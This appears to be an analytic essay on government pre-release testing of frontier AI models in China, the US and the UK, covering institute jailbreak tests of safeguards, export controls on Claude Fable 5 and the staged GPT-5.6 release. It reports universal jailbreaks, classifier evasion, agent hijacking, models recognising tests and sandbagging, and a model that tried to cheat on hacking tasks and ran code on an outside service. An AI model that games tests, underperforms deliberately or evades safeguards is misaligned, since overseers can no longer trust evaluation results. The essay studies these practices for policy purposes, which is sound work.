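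Many Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models. This weakens one reason for testing safeguards, because other people can train a model further to remove its refusals, and the developer can't recall the copies. But it strengthens the case for testing before release what the model could do if someone misused it. When OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025, it first trained versions of them to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and published the results. Other companies that release weights could do the same, but a company giving its model away may not want to pay for this testing.

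Low disclosure is the best-supported of these explanations, partly because it applies to both large and small companies. The Chinese review could still have drawn testers away from biological or cyber risks, as the two-risk model predicts for a firm with a fixed team and a costly delay. To show this shift, researchers would need to know what the same testers were working on before August 2023. Few of these companies had a public chatbot then, so there may have been little testing to displace.

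### Signs that the rules are widening

The review now covers more kinds of service. In July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) announced the filing of seven AI services that run on phones, including Apple's and Samsung's, according to 天极网's *苹果华为三星等品牌7款手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案*. Rules for chatbots that imitate human companions took effect the same month, and the CAC counted one such service among the filings for September and October. These additions mostly concern social harms and content control.

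Other documents are more relevant to loss of control and misuse, but none adds a test for dangerous capabilities to the filing procedure. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* describes draft rules from August 2025 on the ethics of AI research, under which outside experts would re-examine projects on highly autonomous decision systems. In September 2025, TC260 and other bodies published a second version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, a voluntary document that discusses loss of control and access to knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In October, China revised its Cybersecurity Law and added a clause on AI that covers ethics and risk monitoring.

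China also has an organisation that could develop such tests, the China AI Safety and Development Association. When the Carnegie Endowment (2025) examined it, the association mainly represented China in international discussions and didn't appear set up to test advanced models. Some officials are reluctant to tighten the rules for fear of holding back Chinese AI, according to Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025). CSET (2025) reports that TC260 now often delays publishing its standards, so outsiders may not learn quickly if it adds tests for dangerous capabilities.

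## Voluntary testing of AI models by the American and British institutes

The American and British governments mainly test whether AI models can help with biological weapons and hacking, for which the Chinese standard sets no tests. Between 2024 and May 2026, no law in either country required developers to take part, and neither government's institute could stop a release.

The American institute, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

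On 5 May 2026, four weeks before President Trump's executive order on AI, the institute (by then CAISI) extended its testing agreements to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their agreements to match the administration's priorities, and that CAISI had no permanent legal standing. Meta was not among the five companies. CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by then, and often received models with reduced safeguards for them. Experts from other agencies could take part, NIST reported, and the agreements allowed testing in classified facilities. Government testers can therefore compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons, which most companies don't have.

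In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) objected that CAISI's tests focus largely on national security, and she wanted independent researchers to study matters such as data privacy and the reliability of information as well. She also doubted CAISI's independence because it describes itself as the industry's main point of contact in the government.

### The joint tests of late 2024

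The two institutes first published joint results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and for OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. They tested both models for skills in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. For Claude they also tested the safeguards. Some tests were sets of questions, and in others the model worked as an agent with software tools. The results for hacking and software were as follows:

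| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking challenges at apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving an AI model (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |

The institutes got different results when they tested o1's hacking skills. In the American test, o1 solved 18 of 40 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14, but in the British test o1 did worse than the best comparison model. All the American challenges were public, while 32 of the 47 in the full British set were private, so o1 may have learned more about the American ones from its training data. The two sets may also have required different skills, or the difference could be chance, since there were so few challenges. Whatever the reason, a developer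 that relied on only one institute's result could have drawn the wrong conclusion about its model.

The version of o1 that the institutes received also had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The testers worked around these problems, but a version better adapted to tools might score higher, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. OpenAI therefore still had to find out what the finished model could do.

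Both institutes had only a "limited period" of access to each model, and NIST doesn't give the number of days. They shared their findings with the developers before release. For Claude, one finding was that known jailbreaks got past the safeguards in most of the American tests, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The British testers could also routinely get around the safeguards.

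A reviewer with the power to refuse release could have required a fix at this point. In its announcements, NIST doesn't attribute any change in either model to the tests. In its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, Anthropic cites the joint test as part of its effort to work with outside experts. Releasing Claude with weak safeguards was easier to defend then than it would be now, because other models had the same weakness and Claude did significantly worse than human experts on most of the biology questions.

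### Flaws found and fixed in 2025

The developers gave the institutes much more credit a year later. On 12 September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of flaws that government testers had found in their safeguards.

Anthropic asked the institutes to attack its *classifiers*, separate AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers received early versions of the classifiers, documents describing their design, and copies of the model with full protection, partial protection or none. They also saw the score a classifier gave each attempt, so they could tell whether they were getting closer to evading it.

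The American and British institutes found several ways to disguise harmful requests and answers. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses and improved its detection of others. After one attack, it restructured its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped that attack but not similar ones. Anthropic also credits the institutes with identifying areas where it might need more evidence about threats, but doesn't say which tests it added as a result.

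OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two cases. One involved ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites and other software for a customer. CAISI found two security flaws in it. By exploiting both and tricking the agent itself, an attacker could take control of the computer systems the agent was using. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but carried out these attacks on the released version, so a review that ended at release could have missed the flaws.

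The other case concerned safeguards against biological misuse. The British institute began testing these in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the institute's testers access to unreleased safeguards, internal policies and the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations. It also stopped its system from banning the testers' accounts. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports, and in response OpenAI fixed product settings, corrected how it enforced its rules and retrained parts of its classifiers.

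By the end, according to OpenAI, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Attacking the whole system successfully took sophisticated techniques, and developing such an attack set off many warnings. An ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing.

OpenAI also began to measure its monitors against the institute's attacks. This is the clearest case of outside testing adding to a developer's own tests. But OpenAI used the same attacks to improve the monitors, so a better score is partly the result of fitting the monitors to those attacks. The institute reduced this problem by continuing to look for new ones.

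The British institute also tested a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, and took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had given it, The Decoder reports. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version.

The published accounts can be sorted by what the developer did:

| Case | Added testing | Corrected a safeguard | Handed over a task |
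|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, 2024 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | Unclear | Yes, with one redesign | Not reported |
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Not reported | Yes | Not reported |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards | Not reported | Yes, but not verified | Not reported |

Everyone involved had a reason to describe the work as a success. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives strengthening developers' security as one of the work's two aims, so the fixes are evidence of the institute's value as well as the companies' diligence. Still, the accounts are specific enough to believe that the fixes happened. It is harder to tell how many of the flaws mattered, because OpenAI notes that some would have been much harder for real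 attackers to discover without the testers' special access.

### Looking for substitution

In the *system card* for GPT-5.5, the report that accompanies the model, OpenAI lists hacking tests by CAISI, the British institute and the security company Irregular alongside its own. Anthropic likewise describes the institutes' work as additional testing and lists it next to tests that its own staff run with outside experts. A developer that relied on the institutes instead of its own tests would probably show it in its system cards. It might, for example, cite a government hacking test and leave out its own.

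OpenAI's biological safeguards also received more than 5,000 hours of other testing, by its own staff and outsiders, around the time the British institute was attacking them. OpenAI therefore does not appear to have left the testing to the government.

The closest example of a developer handing over a testing task is Anthropic's work on nuclear risks with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons. Anthropic says the government supplied knowledge of the subject and the company supplied technical skills. A private company can't easily replace nuclear weapons experts who hold security clearances, so this looks more like a sensible division of labour than an attempt to save money.

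OpenAI asked outside experts to review its testing of gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company had them review its methods and results rather than repeat the work because training deliberately dangerous versions of the models was expensive. OpenAI changed the final tests on their advice. The reviewers relied on the developer's testing, as the Food and Drug Administration does with drug trials.

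In the earlier two-risk model, substitution might be too small to see because a firm tests less for a risk only to the extent that it expects the reviewer to catch the faults it misses. If the chance of this is 20 per cent instead of 80, and delay costs the firm 5, the firm cuts its testing of the reviewed risk from 50 hours to about 47. The institutes find some weakness in almost every AI model, but a developer can't count on them to find a particular weakness in a short test.

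### Looking for displacement

It is harder to tell whether developers moved effort towards biology and hacking and away from other harms. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI still reports results on hate, self-harm, violence and sexual content, among other harms, and it found the model about as safe as its predecessor. The card also includes four tests of whether the model could help improve AI systems, and that section lists no outside evaluation.

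But a list of tests doesn't show how much work went into each one. A company could keep running an old set of questions about self-harm, with little effort, while assigning all its new staff to testing for hacking. It would then publish the same number of results on self-harm as before. No developer has published the hours it spends testing for each type of harm, so nobody outside the companies can rule this out.

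An increase in developers' biological and hacking tests wouldn't prove that the institutes had displaced other testing either. Before signing the American agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety policies that prioritized these risks. The institutes and the companies also recruit from the same small group of experts, who worry about many of the same dangers. The companies may have influenced the governments' choice of risks as much as the governments influenced theirs.

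A better comparison could start with Delaney and colleagues' survey of published safety research, which ended in July 2024, a month before the first American agreements. Only nine of its 80 papers dealt with testing models for dangerous capabilities, and ten with making models behave reliably on unusual inputs. Researchers could repeat the count for later years and compare Anthropic and OpenAI with Google DeepMind, the third company in the survey, which signed nearly two years after them. The count would still cover only published papers, and companies may keep their most sensitive tests secret.

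Developers may test more in the reviewed areas and still not test enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards at length, found the tests of GPT 5.5 thin and wasn't confident that they would reveal new dangerous abilities (thezvi, *GPT 5.5*). He suggested that every company should run all the tests that any company runs. That would make it harder for a company to choose only tests that suit it, but all the companies would then miss the same problems.

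### Testing time at OpenAI

While the institutes were getting more access, the time available for testing at OpenAI appears to have shrunk. In April 2025 Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that the company was giving staff and outside groups days for evaluations that had previously taken months. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a more capable model. The blogger Goldbach (2025) reproduces the article in *Need Longer AI Testing Time*.

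The sources blamed competition. One person who had tested GPT-4 recalled that testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. A tester with only a week would probably miss a similar problem, unless the methods had improved a lot since then.

OpenAI replied that it had automated some tests and made others more efficient, which had reduced the time they took. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The number of days spent testing is a poor measure of effort. A computer can send a model 10,000 questions overnight, while a biologist might need weeks to judge whether the model's advice would work in a laboratory. Automation helps much more with the first kind of test.

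OpenAI had promised to train special versions of its models to find out how much they could help someone who wanted to misuse them, but according to the article it had done this only in a limited way, with an older model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* noted that the safety report for o3-mini gave such a result for the older GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI answered that there was no agreed recipe for this kind of test and that it was confident in its methods.

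Some tests also used *checkpoints*, versions of a model saved before training ended, instead of the version customers received. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called it bad practice to release a model that differs from the one tested. OpenAI said the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the released versions, but outsiders couldn't check this.

OpenAI spent less time on testing after the first agreements than before them, and competition is a more convincing explanation than reliance on the institutes. OpenAI had few serious rivals when it was testing GPT-4 and many by 2025, and none of the people quoted suggested that it was relying on the institutes. Still, voluntary outside testing didn't prevent the company from shortening its schedule. The shorter schedule may also have limited the outside testers, since a tester who gets access a week before launch has at most a week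 to find anything that could still affect the release.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a long test is less informative if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result, which is called *evaluation awareness*. Many tests are easy to detect. They may involve an invented company with only three emails on its server, or a request that contains everything needed for a crime and nothing else. Descriptions of such tests often appear in a model's training data, and its training may have rewarded it for being especially careful in similar situations.

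This can distort two kinds of result. In a test of safeguards, the model may refuse requests that it would accept from a customer. In a test of its abilities, it may do worse than it could, which researchers call *sandbagging* when it is intentional. Removing the safeguards doesn't solve the second problem, because a model that never refuses may still underperform.

There is evidence that models can behave better when they recognize a test. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that the model sometimes said during tests that it thought it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the tests. OpenAI had an outside group, Apollo Research, test GPT-5.5 specifically for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test.

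A small calculation shows how badly this can mislead a tester. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in response to 2 per cent of harmful requests from customers, but never when it recognises a test. An institute sends it 300 harmful requests:

| Share of test requests that the model recognises | Dangerous answers expected | Chance that the institute sees none |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 3 | 5% |
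| 90% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 99% | 0.06 | 94% |

If the model recognised 90 per cent of requests as tests, the institute would have to send ten times as many to expect the same six dangerous answers, and if it recognised all of them, no number would be enough.

Testers can look in the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, and OpenAI has given several outside organisations access to this reasoning for that purpose. But a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Testers can also make their scenarios more realistic, but this takes time they may not have.

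The problem may get worse as models improve, because developers want models to understand their situation. An assistant that knows which tools it has and who is asking is more useful than one that doesn't. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) makes this point about Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The argument depends on tests showing that the model was either not aware enough of its situation or not skilled enough at acting unnoticed to cause such harm. The reviewers noted that the company would be actively building some of the abilities whose absence was supposed to make the model safe. They recommended that it state in advance what behaviour would invalidate the argument.

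The reviewers also doubted that causing severe harm takes exceptional skill at acting unnoticed. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers without anyone hiding anything.

Evaluation awareness resembles a defeat device in its effect, since the product behaves better in the official test than in use, but the cause is different. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software on purpose and hid it from regulators, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests through ordinary training, without anyone at the company intending it. The company may not know how the model behaves outside tests, because its own tests can mislead it in the same way as the institutes' tests. Adding an outside test of the same kind therefore doesn't help much. A company would come closer to cheating if it discovered that a model behaved well only in tests and kept this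 from the institutes.

Studying ordinary use of an AI model is the equivalent of measuring a car's emissions on the road. OpenAI already does something similar before release by testing new models on prompts that resemble its users' real conversations, with identifying details removed. These prompts give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. But people so rarely ask for help with a biological weapon in ordinary conversations that this method is much better suited to testing for hate speech or self-harm than for the risks that the institutes examine.

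## Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and the American interventions of June 2026

American developers were still giving the government early access to their models voluntarily when President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models hack well enough to count as "covered frontier models".

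The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could give the government up to 30 days of access to a covered model before releasing it to "trusted partners" that the two sides had picked together. The 30 days end at that first, limited release, so the public might wait longer. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR Group.

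Although CAISI also tests models for biological and chemical risks, the framework covers only hacking, so a developer preparing for it has a reason to prioritize hacking in its own tests.

According to the order, nothing in its section on model releases authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing AI models. But this clause limits only that section, so the government still had powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

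### Fable 5 before and after the controls

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing for defensive security work.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in the month before launch the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by transferring staff from various teams. The company also set its classifiers to block many more requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

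In the two-risk model, a firm that can't hire quickly has to take hours from other work, and Anthropic took them from other teams. Anthropic doesn't say how large the enlarged group is or which teams lost people. The move displaced other safety work if those people had been testing the model for other harms, but it increased the company's total safety work if they had been building new features.

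On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report on the letter. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

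Accounts of what happened before the launch conflict. A person close to Anthropic said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to the newspaper Dawn. RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026), a summary on a conservative news site, reports that an official told Axios the administration had pressed Anthropic to pause the release and the company had declined. The administration publicly blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" for the export controls, according to the headline of Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Both accounts could be true if one agency had cleared the model while another objected. In that case, passing one agency's tests would have given Anthropic very little protection.

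The controls followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says it repeated the work and found that weaker models, including some from competitors, could produce the same results. It concluded that the bypass hadn't exposed any of the model's exceptional hacking skills. Even so, it worked with the government to train a new classifier aimed at the reported method. The classifier blocks that method in over 99 per cent of cases, and an older model answers the request instead. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

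The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Users got Fable 5 back the next day, 19 days after they had lost it.

Such a classifier can also interrupt harmless work. Suppose, with invented figures, that users send a million programming requests, 100 of them use the reported method, and the classifier stops 99 of those. If it also flags an extra 0.5 per cent of the harmless requests, it interrupts about 5,000 of them, or roughly 50 for every attempt it stops. That may be worthwhile if each attempt could lead to a serious attack, but not if any cheap model would have given the same help.

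The classifier was either a repair or a case of fitting to the test, depending on who was right about the bypass. If officials were right to worry, Anthropic fixed a fault it had missed. If Anthropic was right, it spent two weeks improving its result on the one item the reviewer cared about, and customers got a slightly worse product with little gain in safety. Anthropic had a strong reason to do the work in either case, because its best model was off the market until the government was satisfied.

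### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic also committed to giving the government earlier access to later models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assigning technical staff to work beside the government's testers. It promised dedicated teams for joint research and a "significant" amount of computing power, but gave no figures for either. If Anthropic takes the people and computers from its own testing, it will shift effort to the government's review without increasing the total.

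To learn of jailbreaks after release, Anthropic is setting up a team to watch the main channels around the clock for reports. It has also launched a scheme for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5.

Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, the company has also begun to draft a scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The draft has four criteria:

| Criterion | A jailbreak scores high if |
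|---|---|
| Gain in capability | it helps even experts, beyond what existing tools can do |
| Breadth | it works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of use | it works on the first or second try |
| Ease of discovery | anyone can find the method online |

The Amazon bypass, as Anthropic describes it, would score low on the first criterion, so the company has an interest in a scale like this. The scale also addresses a real problem, because developers and governments had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks justified taking a model off the market. A shared scale could let a developer spend its time on the worst jailbreaks. Otherwise any published bypass might bring another order, and the developer's safest course is to block whatever was just reported.

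### OpenAI's delay

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before it began a limited release on 26 June. The government approved each of the around 20 companies that got access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but hadn't expected limits this strict. Two White House offices had asked for the limits, the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*.

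OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), a post about the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, it said it was starting with a small group at the government's request, as a "short-term step" towards a wider release. It said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks.

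Press reports describe more pressure. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati broke the story in The Information with *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval on a customer-by-customer basis*, which relays The Information's reporting, Lutnick called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, after the company had shared its plan for a limited release with senior officials. The Decoder says he warned Altman not to go ahead without the agreement of more agencies. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* describes the call as a warning not to release the model publicly without prior approval. A source gave Axios a milder account, in which Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

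All of these sources are anonymous, and the two harsher accounts both come from The Information. Even in the mild account, a cabinet member expected approval before release. Two weeks earlier, he had also shown what he could do to a company that released a model he objected to. The White House denies that the process amounts to approval, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6 After US Scrutiny, CEO Says "Made Many Changes"*. But OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government before the public release on 9 July, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* cites an Axios source who said the Commerce Department had approved the release after further tests.

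This affected OpenAI's incentives much as an approval requirement would, whatever its legal status. With Fable 5, the government instead acted after the launch, which was more like a recall, except that the company needed the government's consent to start selling again.

Critics objected to the lack of rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the result "a backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, saw no consistent rules or firm limits on the state's power (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). On 18 June, Rep. Liccardo wrote to Lutnick to ask about what appeared to be a significant new use of export controls (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

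Because the criteria are unpublished, developers can't tune their models to the test, as carmakers could with the old European emissions test. But they also can't find out in advance what they need to fix. The company in Hangzhou had this problem when it failed China's review without a clear reason. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, predicted that unexplained interventions would make companies slow down their releases, according to Tom's Hardware. Companies might spend some of that extra time on testing and some of it waiting to hear from the government.

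### Looking for the "many changes"

On the day of the public release, Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the review, but he gave no examples. He said officials would test the model and find things, and OpenAI would either fix them or argue that the behaviour was good. Mint's *Sam Altman reveals OpenAI modified ChatGPT-5.6 after US government testing* has the fullest version of his remarks. Nextgov's *OpenAI's advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether OpenAI had altered the models themselves, and that the company didn't answer a request for details.

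OpenAI published one system card at the start of the limited release and another on 9 July, so a reader can compare them. The first is OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) and the second OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The safeguards chapter of the second credits no change to the American government, but several things differ:

| What OpenAI reports | 26 June | 9 July |
|---|---|---|
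| Share of test examples on hacking that its monitoring system flagged | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| The same for users' prompts alone | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| Share of test examples on biology that the system flagged | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Computing time for automated attacks on the safeguards | Over 700,000 hours | Over 700,000 hours |
| Hacking safeguards block about ten times more than those of previous models | Not mentioned | Mentioned |
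| Jailbreak tests by the British institute and four private groups | No results | Results |
| Extra limits on access for high-risk organisations and places | Not mentioned | Mentioned |

OpenAI presents the tenfold increase as part of a more conservative approach. The figure measures how much "potentially harmful activity" the safeguards block, which isn't the same as how many attacks they stop. On difficult test examples, the AI model that makes the final decision to block did about as well as the one for GPT-5.5, and the figures for the whole system hardly changed between the two cards. So OpenAI is probably now blocking many requests that it used to let through as borderline. It admits that this causes trouble for ordinary users and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model.

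Anthropic had reacted similarly. A developer can make a classifier stricter within days, but looking for unknown weaknesses may take months, so a firm that wants its product back on the market will probably start with the classifier.

The automated attacks can't be among the changes, because OpenAI had already reported the same total on 26 June. The tenfold figure might also describe safeguards that were in place by then but that OpenAI had left out of the first card.

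There is better evidence that the delay gave outside testers more time. The four private groups got access on 3 June, 36 days before the public did. They would have had 23 days if OpenAI had released the model to everyone on 26 June. OpenAI says it dealt with all of their findings before the launch. By comparison, some testers of OpenAI's o3 model reportedly had less than a week in the spring of 2025.

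The British institute tested the safeguards in several rounds and in each one found *universal jailbreaks* for hacking, which are methods that work for many different requests without redesign. It often needed only hours to develop one. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones. Officials had held the model back because of its hacking skills, and experts could probably still get past its safeguards when it went on general release. As in 2025, though, the institute's testers had inside access that a real attacker wouldn't have, so the result looks somewhat worse than it is.

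### Which work grew

The reported changes can be sorted by the five uses of a tester's time:

| Change | Main kind of effort | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic doubles its safeguards staff | Faults the reviewer looks for | It did this before the controls |
| Anthropic trains a classifier against the reported bypass | Faults the reviewer looks for, or fitting to the test | The two sides disagree about the danger |
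| Anthropic offers staff and computing power for government tests | Faults the reviewer looks for | It gave no amounts |
| Anthropic drafts a severity scale | Documents | The scale may also help it choose what to fix |
| Anthropic sets up a round-the-clock team and a reporting scheme | Monitoring after release | It had only just announced them |
| OpenAI blocks more hacking requests and limits access | Faults the reviewer looks for | Some of this may predate 26 June |
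| OpenAI fixes jailbreaks that outsiders found | Faults the reviewer looks for | The named finders were British or private |
| OpenAI adds tests of whether GPT-5.6 would sabotage safety research | Other faults | The British institute ran them |
| OpenAI publishes a second system card | Documents | It had planned to do so anyway |

Nearly all the work concerns hacking. Only the British institute clearly looked for a different kind of fault, and it found no confirmed case of the model sabotaging safety research unprompted.

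In its June card, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce forbidden sexual content in about 0.07 per cent of cases, up from 0.05 per cent for its predecessor. It also found that the model handled the most dangerous biology prompts safely 94.3 per cent of the time, down from 95.8. The July card repeats these figures, and there is no sign that OpenAI used the extra two weeks to improve the results.

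The unchanged figures are weak evidence of neglect. OpenAI considered the sexual content figure low enough and may have seen no reason to repeat the tests within two weeks. It had also strengthened other protections against biological misuse that these prompts don't test. As with the passenger sides of the SUVs, the figures are also consistent with a firm adding effort in one area and leaving the others as they were.

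### After the summer deadline

The voluntary framework was due on 1 August. The government hasn't published the framework, and the tests behind it are classified by design, so outsiders can't check which models it covers or how long the reviews take. Agencies may share their assessments with developers, which would let a company learn what the government looks for while its customers and competitors still don't know.

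Updates to existing models pose a problem that the order doesn't address. On 6 August, four weeks after the public release, OpenAI put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT but kept the July version in its programming tool Codex, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). Two models then had the same name. Requiring a 30-day review for each update would give developers a reason to postpone small repairs, but exempting updates would mean a developer could get a very cautious version through the review and make it less cautious later.

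This could happen without either company being dishonest. Both said at launch that they would make their safeguards block fewer harmless requests. Better classifiers could achieve this without letting more attacks through, but a company could also achieve it by lowering its standard without anyone outside noticing. European regulators had the same difficulty with cars that performed best on the day of the official test, and eventually added checks on cars already in use.

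Washington has also reportedly asked to test new models before the British institute does. If the American tests came first and the launch date stayed the same, the British testers would have less time. The GPT-5.6 case suggests that losing this time could matter, since the institute kept finding universal jailbreaks until the launch. But a developer could fix the problems the Americans found before the British tests began, so that the British testers would spend their time on a stronger version. The effect depends largely on whether the British tests would still end early enough for the developer to act on the results.

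### Other reasons for the same changes

The companies had their own reasons to do much of the work in these two cases, so the government was not responsible for all of it. The new models were better at hacking than earlier ones, and Anthropic had already restricted its first Mythos model in April, before any government order. OpenAI's own safety policy required stronger safeguards for models as capable as GPT-5.6. A company planning to sell such a model to everyone would probably have put more people on its safeguards even if the government had taken no interest.

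Anthropic says it spent the ten weeks before 30 June working with the government as officials developed the approach in the order. It must therefore have known that some kind of review was coming when it doubled its safeguards team in May and early June. The timing doesn't show whether the doubling was an early response to the review or a decision the company would have made anyway.

Another possible explanation for OpenAI's fixes is the testing that the British institute and the private groups were doing at the same time as the Americans. These testers worked under voluntary arrangements, and the private groups had begun more than three weeks before the limited release. The American request may have mattered mainly because it gave them more time.

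The companies' own AI agents also caused security incidents that summer. Anthropic and OpenAI then paused some of their work and moved staff without being ordered to. The incidents came to light after both models were generally available, so they can't explain the changes of June and early July. But they are a strong alternative explanation for anything the companies did later, including any growth in their security teams by the autumn. The pauses also show that a developer will sometimes accept a costly delay when no reviewer demands it. In the two-risk model, a firm learns from an incident that a fault does more damage than it had assumed, and it then tests harder for that fault with or without a review.

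Earlier, smaller warnings had come from the British institute's hacking tests. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12 per cent of samples, and during one impossible task it ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute. These incidents, which OpenAI reported in July, could have prompted new precautions regardless of what American officials thought.

Most of this evidence comes from the two companies, and both had reasons to present it in their favour. Anthropic needed to show that the bypass was minor and that it had cooperated anyway. Altman praised officials whose consent he would need again for the next model, and his vague claim of "many changes" made both them and his company look good. The only source here for CAISI's favourable opinion of Fable 5's safeguards is Anthropic's summary. The figures are more useful than the descriptions, but no outsider can check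 the 99 per cent or the tenfold increase.

Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also released new models in the week of 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*. If the government did not intervene with one of these companies, researchers could compare how that company's safeguards and testing staff changed over the summer with the changes at Anthropic and OpenAI. Every developer had seen what happened to Fable 5, and Meta's and SpaceXAI's models may have been less capable of hacking, so the comparison would be imperfect, but it would be more informative than comparing one company's announcements before and after a single phone call.

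## AI laws and bills that would require testing or allow a release to be blocked

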